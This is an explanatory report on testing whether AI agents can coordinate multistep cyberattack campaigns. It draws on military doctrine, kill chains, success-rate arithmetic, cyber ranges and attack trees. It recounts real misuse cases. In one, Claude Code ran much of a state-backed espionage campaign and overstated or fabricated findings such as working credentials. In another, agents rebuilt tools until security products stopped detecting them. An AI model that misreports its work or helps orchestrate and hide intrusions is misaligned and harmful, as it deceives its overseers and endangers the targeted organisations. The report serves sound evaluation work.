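# Measuring an AI agent's capacity to coordinate multistep campaigns

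## Campaigns, command and control, and tests for dangerous capabilities

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. AI developers and government institutes test whether agents could cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Many of these tests check one skill at a time, but large-scale harm more often takes a campaign, which is a series of dependent actions directed at one objective over time, possibly against resistance. An agent could have every skill a campaign needs and still fail to combine them, while another with moderate skills could get further by combining them well. Testing each skill separately would not show which agent is better at carrying out a campaign.

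Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from armed forces. Their doctrine (official written guidance on how a force should operate) covers ordering, timing and revising actions at length. Security engineers later borrowed several of the terms and changed some of their meanings.

### Command and control

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) defines command and control as the means by which a commander recognizes what needs to be done and makes sure the right actions follow. It says that command and control will not by itself destroy a target or deliver supplies, but ranks it above every other activity in war because without it campaigns are impossible and units turn into mobs.

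The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) gives a more legal definition of command and control, taken from doctrine that all the U.S. services share: the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. This definition fits software badly because AI agents are not designated commanders. The Marines' version fits better because they say that any system of interacting parts, such as a sports team or a living organism, needs some form of command and control.

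The U.S. Marine Corps treats command as the exercise of authority and control as feedback, the flow of information about the results of the last action, which lets the commander adjust the next one. The Marines credit this idea of control to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*. It departs from the traditional view, in which both command and control run from the senior officer down to the troops. The notes to the Marine Corps text quote an older official definition of control as "physical or psychological pressures" that make a group respond as directed. The Army stays closer to the old meaning and calls control the regulation of forces, though it lists feedback among control's elements.

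For an AI agent, command and control means directing forces toward an objective and using feedback to correct them, where the "forces" may be programs, accounts or other agents. The Army shortens the phrase to C2, which can cause confusion because security engineers use the same abbreviation for the channel through which an intruder sends instructions to machines the intruder already controls. An agent could direct a campaign well without such a channel, and a program could operate the channel perfectly without any information about the campaign's purpose.

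### Between strategy and tactics

An invented example illustrates the remaining ideas. A town council plans to sell the public library to a developer and will vote in March. A group of residents wants to stop the sale.

For the residents, strategy is the aim of keeping a free library in the town. Tactics are the separate efforts, such as a petition stall, a speech or an interview with the local paper. The operational level, between the two, is working out how these efforts depend on each other. The council will debate a petition only if it has enough valid signatures, the paper will cover the debate only once a date is set, and wavering councillors will support the library only after the coverage. Even a well-run stall is little use if the group hands in the petition after the vote.

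*The Campaign*, the opening chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine on campaigning, describes the operational level as the level at which a commander decides when, where, for what purpose and under what conditions to fight or refuse to fight. A military campaign is a series of related operations aimed at a strategic or operational objective within a given time and space. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) defines an operation as a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose. According to the manual, tactical operations become "a series of disconnected and unfocused actions" without the larger context.

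The size of a force does not determine whether it can produce a strategic effect. In the Second World War this usually took whole armies or fleets, but the Marines note that in Somalia a squad or even one person could do it. A campaign is also not always obvious from outside. The Marines place the 1986 American air strike on Libya in a longer series of naval operations, sanctions and diplomatic moves against Libya's support for terrorism, though the strike looked like a single reprisal for a bombing in Berlin.

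The Marines' standard example of why the operational level matters is Vietnam, where American forces won a succession of engagements and lost the war. But they also say that operational competence is meaningless in a force that cannot get results at the tactical level. Similarly, a clever timetable doesn't help if none of the residents can write a petition that the council will accept. Both claims rest on historical examples, which show that each kind of failure happens but not how much of a given result came from coordination rather than tactical skill.

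The counterpart of the operational level in an AI agent is orchestration, which means choosing, ordering and combining actions, tools or helper agents to reach the objective. Planning is part of this. The Lightning Press, which publishes a guide to US joint doctrine (chiefly Joint Publications 3-0 on operations and 5-0 on planning), describes joint planning as working out how to use the available means, which for the residents might be twenty volunteers and a borrowed table, in time and space to achieve the ends, while considering the risks.

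### Intent and freedom to act

The Army, again following joint doctrine, uses the commander's intent to guide subordinates when events depart from the plan. The intent is a short, clear statement of the operation's purpose and of the conditions that should hold at the end, and it lets subordinates act without further orders. The Army thinks an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The residents' intent could be that, after the vote, the building is still a public library and they are still on speaking terms with the council.

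Mission command is the Army's name for an approach that relies on such statements. The commander's mission orders tell subordinates what result to achieve and let them choose the method. Under mission command, if the volunteers at the Saturday stall arrive to find the high street closed for roadworks, they move to the school gate and tell the organizer afterwards. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. People follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, and then depart from it only in ways that serve the intent.

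The approach goes back to Prussian reformers who realized, after Napoleon defeated Prussia, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army's American example is an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman which army to break but did not give him a plan for doing it. Grant did ask to see Sherman's own plan as early as possible.

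The opposite approach, which the Marines call detailed command and control, centralizes decisions and minimizes subordinates' discretion. The Marines compare it to a chess player moving pieces, and prefer the willing cooperation of a basketball team. The Army is more open to it because some operations, such as an air assault, need tight synchronization and therefore tight control, while a pursuit needs much less.

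Mission command separates stating a purpose from choosing the means, and this division of labor carries over to testing AI agents. A tester who gives an agent only the objective and the limits has written something like a mission order, and the agent has to plan and coordinate the steps itself. If the tester also provides a numbered list of steps, the tester has already done the orchestrating. Much of the rest of mission command does not carry over. It rests on trust between people, shared training and personal leadership, and it is unclear what would play those parts in a system made of one model and its tools.

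### The loop, and what happens when things change

John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed the best-known model of command and control, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Observing means taking in information about oneself, the surroundings and the opponent, and orienting means making sense of it. A decision and an action follow, the action changes the situation, and the loop starts again.

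Suppose the council brings the library vote forward by two weeks. A resident spots the change in a published agenda, which is observation. The group works out that the petition is now due on Friday and that the newspaper feature will appear too late to matter, which is orientation. It decides to drop the feature and put everyone on the stalls, does so, and counts signatures on Wednesday to see whether the new plan is working. The council has its own loop, and may notice the crowds at the stalls and offer a compromise meant to split the group.

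The Marines hold that in any conflict, the side that gets around the loop faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, because the slower side is always responding to a situation that has already passed. They add that speed must serve meaningful action and that patience is sometimes right. This is a plausible model of many contests, but they give no measurements of how large the advantage is or when it runs out. They also conclude that, because war is a contest of wills, the effectiveness of command and control can only be judged relative to an enemy. By that standard, a run against a target that never reacts tests only part of an agent's capacity to coordinate a campaign.

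An AI agent's basic cycle is similar to Boyd's. A scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, passes the result of each action back to the model. The similarity is limited, because the scaffold ensures that the model has something to observe, but orientation requires the model to understand what the result means for its plan, and repeating the loop does not provide that understanding.

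An agent may learn from feedback that it needs to adapt or recover. Adaptation is changing the plan when the situation changes for reasons other than the agent's own errors, as when the council moves the vote. Recovery is noticing one's own failed or mistaken action and getting back to a state from which the objective can be reached. The residents would need to recover if they found that none of their signatures counted because the petition form had no space for an address. The repair rate is the share of failed steps that the agent notices and fixes. If the residents made four such mistakes during the campaign and noticed and fixed three, their repair rate would be 75 percent (the town and the figures are invented).

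Commanders also plan for what might happen next. A branch is a prepared alternative within the current operation, such as "if they bring the vote forward, we skip the newspaper." A sequel is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends. If the residents win, they might apply for the building to have protected status, and if they lose, they might challenge the sale. The Army wants commanders to spend their time on branches and sequels and leave the details of current operations to subordinates. But it also quotes with approval the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan extends with certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, which is in some tension with planning so far ahead. The usual answer is that a branch can save time even if events only roughly match it. Testers need a record of the earlier plan to tell a prepared branch from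 an improvised change, because both can lead to the same action.

### How "campaign" entered cybersecurity

The word "campaign" took hold in computer security with *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defense company Lockheed Martin. In it, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) argued that the usual defenses were not enough against what they called advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced, trained adversaries who run intrusion campaigns over several years. Antivirus programs and intrusion detection dealt with vulnerabilities, and incident response began from the assumption that an intruder had already succeeded.

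They responded by describing an intrusion as a "kill chain". In an article that discusses the idea alongside Boyd's loop, AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, points out that the phrase is military. A Packt handbook lists the seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The sixth stage is C2 in the security engineers' sense, meaning the instruction channel. In the military sense, command and control would cover the direction of all seven stages.

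The model appealed to defenders because it treats an attack as a chain in which each stage depends on the ones before it. The intruder has to complete every stage, so the defender has to break only one. Until then, a common complaint in the field had been that the attacker needs to be lucky once and the defender every time. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, describes the paper's effect on thinking about defense as a seismic shift. The Packt handbook estimates a score of 95 out of 100 for a defensive strategy built on the model. These practitioners' judgments are good evidence that the idea spread, but weaker evidence about how many attacks it has stopped.

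Breaking one link in the kill chain stops a single intrusion, but it may not stop a campaign. The paper is about adversaries who persist for years, and they will respond to a broken link by trying again or going around it. A campaign in this sense contains many chains, some of which fail. In the library example, a council clerk who rejects the first petition has stopped that petition, but whether the campaign ends depends on what the residents do next. The kill chain is drawn as seven boxes in a row, with no place for going back or choosing another route, so a test that only counts how many boxes an agent fills will measure little of its ability to adapt or recover.

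### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The Marines' 1996 text describes judgment as a purely human skill, beyond any artificial intelligence of the time. Testers now treat that claim as something to check for each model.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm, whether or not it is inclined to. Toby Shevlane and colleagues made the case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research centers. They paired these tests with alignment evaluations, which assess the inclination, and wanted both to inform decisions about training, releasing and securing a model. Their list of dangerous capabilities included long-horizon planning, offensive cyber skills and manipulation, among others. Planning is an odd item on that list because it does damage mostly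 through the other capabilities it puts to use, while manipulation can do damage directly. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that the idea of testing for planning is about as old as that of testing frontier models for danger.

Early tests were largely question sets, which check what a model knows. They cost little to run and a program can grade them, but a model that answers every question about council procedure may still be unable to file a petition. Atomic tasks came next. Each one tests a single skill in isolation, from a prepared starting point. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The agent has to act, and may need many actions, but the tester has already chosen the problem, removed most of what is irrelevant and guaranteed that a solution exists. For the residents,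 the equivalent would be writing one press release after being given the facts, the deadline and the editor's address.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attack and defense, remove more of that help. The agent typically starts at one point in the network with an objective somewhere else, and what it finds on one machine may matter only several steps later on another. This restores the dependence between actions that makes something a campaign. The residents' equivalent would be a mock town with a clerk, a calendar and perhaps a developer who fights back. Many ranges have no active defender to play the developer's part.

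Most runs on a hard range end short of the objective, so testers score partial progress using milestones, which are intermediate states they can check. They also limit how long an agent may keep trying, usually with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one run, which serves as a measure of computing effort. An agent that stalls at the fourth milestone on a small budget may get past it on a larger one, so a score is hard to interpret without its budget. It is also hard to interpret without the scaffold, because the score reflects the model and scaffold together, and a model with a poor memory system can lose track of a campaign it would otherwise have finished.

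## Deciding whether coordination is the right thing to measure

A test of a whole campaign takes more work to build than a set of atomic tasks, and its score is harder to interpret. The extra work is justified only if coordination is scarce among attackers or the agents working for them. If most attacks depend on one rare technical skill, a tester would learn more by testing that skill alone. Military doctrine supports the first part of the case for measuring coordination, but the rest depends on claims about AI agents and their users that doctrine does not address.

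### From doctrine to AI agents

The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Campaigning* (*MCDP 1-2*, 1997) begins with the point that tactical success does not by itself guarantee victory in war.

Doctrine also states that a force must revise its plan as it goes. The U.S. Marine Corps text on command and control opens with an invented battle in which one company commander turns his troops to meet an enemy column and ambushes it. Elsewhere, a lieutenant reports that the hill he is about to attack is deserted, but his captain insists on the scheduled bombardment because the battalion has a timetable. The story shows what the Marine Corps means by adaptation, but it is not evidence that a force must adapt, because it was written to make that point.

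The Marines rank command and control highly, and in the foreword to the same Marine Corps text they remark that equipment is only a means to an end, to explain why the doctrine does not depend on a particular technology. Neither statement shows that coordination counts for more than weapons, because neither indicates how much a force with fixed equipment would gain by coordinating better.

Applying all this to AI agents requires four more claims, none of which the Marines make. The first is that serious harm from agents comes through campaigns rather than single acts. The second is that agents differ in coordination by more than their separate skills predict. The third is that coordination is scarce, so an agent capable of it gives its user something new. The fourth is that tests of isolated skills fail to measure it.

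The claim about campaigns is well supported in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI can now support attackers at several stages of a typical attack. Whether agents differ in coordination beyond their skills is an empirical question, which a later section examines by comparing models that are about equal on atomic tasks but unequal on scenarios. The claim about scarcity is the weakest. The Marines wrote for a force that already has trained troops and wants to use them well, so they had no reason to ask whether an attacker lacks skills or coordination.

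Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a benchmark built from attack scenarios, calls orchestration the "distinguishing competency" that separates operational capability from technical proficiency. Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, says models commonly do well on single tasks, such as generating code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to sequence the tasks, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors. It gives no success rates to support this, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because running such evaluations is its business.

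Irregular also concludes that task-only tests underestimate risk, but this doesn't follow from the failures it describes. If a model passes every task but cannot chain them, its task scores make it look more dangerous than it is. Task-only tests would underestimate the risk from an agent that has middling skills but combines them well.

### What the arithmetic supports

A simple formula shows why long chains make coordination look important. Suppose a campaign has n steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p and has a repair rate of r. A step can then end well in two ways: it works at once, with probability p, or it fails and the agent repairs it, with probability (1 − p)r. The chance of completing the whole campaign is

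(p + (1 − p)r)^n

A realistic value for n is 32, the number of steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rely on this simulation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and consider it the best public proxy for multistep capability. The success and repair rates below are invented. An agent that succeeds at 95 percent of steps and repairs nothing completes a 32-step campaign 19 percent of the time. If it repairs 80 percent of its failures, it completes the campaign 72 percent of the time. If it instead succeeds at 97 percent of steps and repairs nothing, it completes the campaign only 38 percent of the time.

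This comparison overstates the advantage of repair over skill. The chance that a step fails and stays failed is (1 − p)(1 − r), so skill and repair count equally in the formula. But a repair rate of 0.8 removes four fifths of the lasting failures, while going from 95 to 97 percent removes only two fifths. An agent with no repair could match the 72 percent by getting each step right 99 percent of the time. The formula does show that small differences per step compound over a long chain, and that an agent can gain them through either repair or skill. It doesn't show which of the two is easier to improve, and it leaves out choosing and ordering the steps, which is most of orchestration.

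The lesson reverses when the steps are uneven. If 31 steps each succeed 99 percent of the time and one succeeds 5 percent of the time (these figures are also invented), the campaign succeeds less than 4 percent of the time. Raising the weak step to 90 percent would bring the campaign's success rate to 66 percent, whereas perfecting the other 31 would bring it only to 5 percent. Applying a repair rate of 0.8 to the weak step would give 81 percent for that step, but that figure would be meaningless because an agent that fails a step for lack of skill will mostly fail the repair too.

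The formula rests on three assumptions:

- **The steps are independent.** Suppose an agent understands the network in half its runs and then never fails, while in the other half it gets 90 percent of steps right. Its average is still 95 percent per step, but it completes 52 percent of campaigns without any repair, not 19.
- **The objective requires every step.** Real campaigns often offer alternatives. For gaining first access, Anterola and colleagues combine two routes as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the chances of each, so two even chances make 75 percent.
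- **Errors are reversible.** Some mistakes alert a defender or destroy something the agent needed. If half the failures in the earlier example were beyond repair, the effective repair rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and success from 72 to 38 percent.

Anterola and colleagues avoid part of the independence problem by defining each probability as the chance that a phase succeeds given that all earlier phases did. Multiplying these probabilities follows the chain rule and doesn't require independence, although Anterola and colleagues still neglect correlation between stages when they fill in the numbers. A tester who multiplies scores from atomic tasks gets a different quantity, because each atomic task begins from a state the tester prepared, while in a campaign the agent begins each step from whatever its earlier work left behind.

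### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the main real case. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

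Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each escalation, first from reconnaissance to active exploitation, then to the use of stolen credentials, and finally to the removal of data. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. The group put its own development effort into connecting them to the model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that cyber capability increasingly comes from orchestrating widely available resources. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* interprets the case the same way. It adds that each request looked like routine security work on its own, and that the intrusion was visible only across the sequence of requests. On this evidence, a campaign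 can succeed against serious targets without a rare tool or technique, as the argument from doctrine implies.

It is harder to tell who did the coordinating, because Anthropic describes Claude's role in two ways. It calls Claude the orchestrator that broke attacks into tasks for subordinate copies of itself. It also writes that orchestration logic in the group's framework tracked the attack, managed the moves between phases and collected results, while Claude carried out individual components without seeing the wider purpose. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls this the first autonomous cyber attack. That seems too strong, because people approved every escalation. The case shows that a model, a scaffold and a few people coordinated a campaign together. It is weaker evidence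 that the model could have done so with a generic scaffold and no people approving escalations.

Claude's weak point was recovering from errors. It often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. People had to check its claims, and Irregular writes that this slowed the campaign. The repair rate in the formula depends on noticing errors, and people did much of that noticing. A false report of success may do more damage than an open failure, because the next step builds on it.

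To place GTG-1002 in a larger population, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they scored each account from 0 to 100 for risk and mapped its behavior onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, risk correlated only weakly with technical sophistication (0.28) and the number of techniques used (0.27), each of which explains under a tenth of the variation in risk. The researchers conclude that what separates low-risk from high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration".

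The data support the negative half of that sentence better than the positive half. ATT&CK has no entries for autonomous orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across accounts, and the claim depends heavily on GTG-1002 itself. The best marker of risk that they could count was a technique. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between machines inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall. The score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, so an operation that the model largely ran would rank high partly because of how the score is defined.

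### One scarce skill as the bottleneck

The most developed alternative comes from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is dangerous mainly where it sharply reduces the time, money or expertise that a stage of an attack requires. Finding an unknown vulnerability, for example, can take months of expert work, which has kept many attackers out. If AI removes that obstacle, they can attack without becoming any better organized. A tester should therefore find the stages that require the most time, money or expertise and measure how much AI reduces those requirements.

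To find those stages, they asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate the resources a median Google expert would need to reproduce each phase of thirteen major historical attacks without AI. They call any phase that takes at least 10 percent of the total a bottleneck. Weaponization, the preparation of the means of attack, averaged 36 percent of the total, and reconnaissance 19 percent. Attacks with such uneven phases resemble the chain with one step at 5 percent, where coordinating the other 31 steps better achieves almost nothing. In the library example from the previous section, a better timetable would not help the residents if a valid petition needed a legal document that none of them could draft.

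Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a list of the skills it thinks testers should assess, includes a separate category for a related idea, "cyber-strengths". These are single advantages, such as the ability to break common encryption, that would let an attacker into otherwise secure targets or multiply the number of attacks.

The survey could hardly have found coordination to be a bottleneck, however, because the experts priced each phase from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done. They were estimating the cost of executing a plan that the attackers had already made, tested and corrected, and no phase included the cost of making that plan. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. Leaving out the SolarWinds attack cuts the mean cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

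Rodriguez and colleagues' test was aimed at particular skills, but it also exposed problems with coordination. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 11 of 50 challenges. The researchers report that models made errors in commands, but also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck in loops of minor variations, which are failures to revise a plan.

An agent may also be able to go around a bottleneck. Suppose the chain with one step at 5 percent has a second route past that step that works 40 percent of the time (invented again). If the agent finds the route and tries both, the step succeeds 43 percent of the time and the campaign 31 percent, up from under 4. GTG-1002 got into some of its targets with ordinary tools, which suggests that many networks have an easier way in. Well-defended networks may not, and the bottleneck view looks right for those. If one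 step is far harder than the rest and the agent can't go around it, that step is the one to test.

Nobody has established how common such cases are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists the analysis of capability bottlenecks among the foundational work that researchers have yet to do.

### Coordination as general ability

A long software project requires planning, sequencing and correcting mistakes, just as an attack does, and tests of software work are cheaper, safer and more plentiful than simulated intrusions. One could therefore argue that a cyber evaluation should measure only cyber skills and leave coordination to general tests of agents. Marine Corps doctrine lends this argument some support, since the Marines think that sports teams and living organisms need command and control too.

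Irregular took this position in its own list of skills. It left out agentic reasoning, planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity, though it acknowledged that weakness in them commonly holds models back. Elsewhere, Irregular calls orchestration the distinguishing competency. These positions are compatible because a general ability can still decide whether an attack succeeds. In practice, testers disagree about where orchestration belongs. The SOLVE+ difficulty scale, for example, gives it a separate weight.

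A stronger form of the objection is that a campaign test is redundant. If scores on general agent tests already predict how far a model gets in a simulated campaign, the campaign test adds expense and little information. But they may not predict it closely. A software project rarely has an opponent, most of its errors are reversible, and its tests usually show the agent whether a change worked. An intruder has to work out from partial signs whether a step succeeded, and a careless attempt can end the operation. These differences suggest a gap between general scores and campaign performance, but they don't prove there is one. A tester with a small budget could reasonably screen models with general tests and build a campaign only for those that pass.

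### Attackers who coordinate for themselves

Organized attackers already have people who plan. On this view, they lack labor, and an agent that carries out single tasks well supplies it even if it can't run a campaign. GTG-1002, in which people set the objectives and controlled the escalations, fits this view, as do later cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and notes that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and making money from the results. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. A tester who measured only autonomous coordination could give a low score to a model that was already doing great damage under human direction.

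The usual reply is that human coordinators are scarce. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that the number of skilled operators who can plan, execute and adapt a campaign often limits how many campaigns an attacker can run. It cites Jon Bateman's analysis of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which became markedly less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion. But the Russians had also used up their initial technical resources, so a shortage of operators may not fully explain the decline. The working times from GTG-1002 are more direct evidence. Even the least favorable pairing is one hour of the model's work to ten minutes of a person's, a ratio of six to one, so one operator could supervise several intrusions at once.

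That reply works for the number of attacks but not for their severity. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate, because autonomy makes operations faster, cheaper and more numerous, while the damage from each one depends on many other factors. A high coordination score is therefore a reason to expect more campaigns, but campaigns could still be severe even if the score is low.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

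Which of these views is right depends on what the attacker already has. The 2026 campaigns include at least one example of most kinds of attacker, but Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and sees only the use of its own models.

A novice has neither the skills nor the plan for a campaign. Irregular expects novices to delegate planning and troubleshooting to the model, which in its view transforms what they can do, whereas experienced practitioners only get faster. The model's ability to coordinate and to recover from failures matters most for novices, because they cannot tell when it reports a success that never happened. The model also needs the skills that the novice lacks.

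Good evidence about true novices is missing. The nearest case is GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against European political parties, media and the companies that serve them. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, partly through a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic presents the case as AI closing the gap between amateurs and professionals, but does not say how skilled the person was at the start. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organizations, included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

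Criminal groups usually have working methods and want to repeat them cheaply, so the coordination useful to them is running many similar intrusions in parallel with little supervision. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used one working method with small adjustments against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, labeled GTG-50014, broke into a software provider and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

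Publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had to build. A tester concerned with this kind of attacker should therefore give the agent a capable scaffold and record how much human time each success takes. Testing whether the model can coordinate unaided would measure an ability that criminals no longer need from it.

States already have planners, money and patience. Just Security sets its threshold for the most capable autonomous agents at work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars, which a state can already afford. A rare skill, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, probably adds more to a state's capabilities than another coordinator would. For example, GTG-10007, which Anthropic describes as an espionage operation, ran an automated research program that found several unknown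 vulnerabilities in a major security product.

States also gain from adaptation at machine speed. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them Ukrainian. Its AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's tools, then rebuilt the tools until they were no longer detected. A person still made each targeting decision. For an attacker like this, a tester would do best to measure the hardest skills separately and to test adaptation against a defender that responds. The tester could leave out strategic planning, since people already do it.

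A tester can make this choice provisionally on paper. After choosing an attacker, they list the steps of a plausible campaign and mark the ones that the attacker or public software would handle. They assign each remaining step a success rate from existing atomic tests, then raise each rate in turn to see how much the campaign's overall success rate changes. If one step accounts for most of the change and has no alternative, a test of that skill is the better choice. If no single step makes much difference, the failures are spread along the chain, and only a run through the whole campaign will show whether the agent can recover from them.

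## Specifying the campaign and rating its difficulty

Before building a whole campaign, a tester has to settle five things: who the attacker is, what they want, what access they start with, who or what resists them, and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change how hard the campaign is. For example, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which sets out a difficulty scale for single hacking challenges, does not rate the software flaw Heartbleed by itself, because the difficulty of exploiting it depends on what the solver knows, which system they are attacking and what they hope to get from it.

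In the library example, the actor might be twenty resident volunteers with no lawyer, and their objective might be to keep the building a public library. They start out knowing the date of the vote and the councillors' names. The developer, who has a press officer, opposes them. The campaign succeeds if the council still owns and runs the library a month after the vote. If the residents also started with a leaked list of the undecided councillors, the campaign would be much easier, even though the objective would be the same.

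### The five decisions

The choice of actor determines how much help the agent gets, such as a ready-made scaffold or a person who approves each phase. The objective should be short enough to give as a mission order. The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network from the previous section, is a good model. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its objective is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, and its designers group the 32 steps into nine milestones.

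Tests differ widely in the access they give the agent at the start. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent receives the address of the entry point and, where it needs them, login details for its own machine, but no network map or internal passwords. Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on ranges at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said in a talk published as *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute's ranges at the time assumed the attacker was already inside the network. That is a reasonable way to focus on the later stages, but success on such a range is not evidence that the agent could have broken in.

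Resistance can be absent, passive or active. A passive monitor records what a defender would have noticed, while an active defender responds, as a second agent does in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. The tester also has to decide what happens when the agent is detected. If an alarm ends the run, a cautious agent will do better than a fast one, but if the alarm only goes into a log, the fast agent may do better.

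Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that a single attacker goal allows several sensible success criteria. Suppose the council postpones the library sale for a year. The residents have succeeded if the criterion is "no sale at the March vote" and failed if it is "the library is safe". The tester might also require that the residents caused the result, since the sale could fall through because the developer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. In security testing, the capture-the-flag criterion, which requires the agent to find a hidden text, is easy to check. Ghanem prefers ranges that check for real effects, such as whether data left the network, because finding the text doesn't show that the agent could have used its access for anything.

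### From an incident to an attack tree

After making the five decisions, the designer needs to map the ways the campaign could go, usually with an attack tree. Schneier (1999), *Attack Trees*, popularized the method and uses the example of opening a safe. That goal is at the root, and below it are four alternatives, including cutting the safe open and learning the combination, each of which can divide further. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while an AND node requires all of its branches. The designer can then assign a cost to each of the lowest nodes and work upward. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

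This arithmetic shows what happens when a defender blocks a route. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest way in becomes another branch that costs only $60,000. An agent test can similarly close the easiest branch and check whether the agent finds the next easiest. Schneier adds that the attacker's skill, money and tolerance for risk determine which branches matter, so the designer needs to choose the attacker before drawing the tree.

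Plain attack trees have no notation for order. An AND node shows that the residents need signatures and a debate, but not that the signatures must come first. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave a formal definition to a third kind of node, SAND, whose branches must succeed in a fixed sequence. With it, the library campaign could be

OR(SAND(AND(signatures, sponsor), debate, coverage), SAND(lawyer, injunction))

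The residents can collect signatures and find a sponsoring councillor in either order, but the debate has to come after both, and the newspaper coverage after the debate. The second route goes through the courts. Formally, a tree represents a set of graphs, one for each way of reaching the goal, so this tree represents two.

Those graphs contain no loops, so the tree can't represent recovery, which is one of the abilities the test is meant to measure. The tree records which routes exist, and the tester has to look for recovery in the log of the run. Jhawar and colleagues acknowledge that other notations can express more general kinds of ordering, but they find those notations harder to read.

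Irregular builds the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, its private benchmark, from trees like these. It analyzes a real incident to identify the attacker's decisions, the constraints on them and the conditions in the victim's systems. It turns these into an attack tree and marks each node with the capabilities it requires and the features of the environment it depends on. It then builds a new environment that preserves this structure but copies no published challenge, so that a model can't succeed by remembering one.

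The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, can illustrate the method, using a simplified tree made up for this example. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how attackers entered through a website for consumer disputes and reached the personal information of at least 145.5 million people. After its own investigation, Equifax blamed four factors: identification, detection, the segmentation of access to databases, and data governance. At the level of stages, the tree is a SAND node with three branches: getting in, reaching the databases and removing the records. Each factor becomes a precondition, so attackers can get in only if the company has failed to identify a weakness, reach the databases only if segmentation and governance are poor, and remove the records only if detection fails for long enough. The new environment might be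 a hospital or a shipping firm with the same four weaknesses in a different layout.

A past incident shows only the route the attackers took, but an attack tree also needs the routes they could have taken. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has a tool for recording incidents. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes the latest version, which represents an incident as connected actions, conditions and decision points and suggests techniques that investigators may have missed. These suggestions help complete the record of the incident, but the designer still has to add the alternative routes and will miss some. Schneier advises passing the tree to someone else for additions, possibly over several months, and concedes that it may still omit an attack. The tester should decide in advance how to score an agent that reaches the objective by a route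 not in the tree, since it would be odd to mark the agent down for missing milestones it didn't need.

### Task, path and campaign

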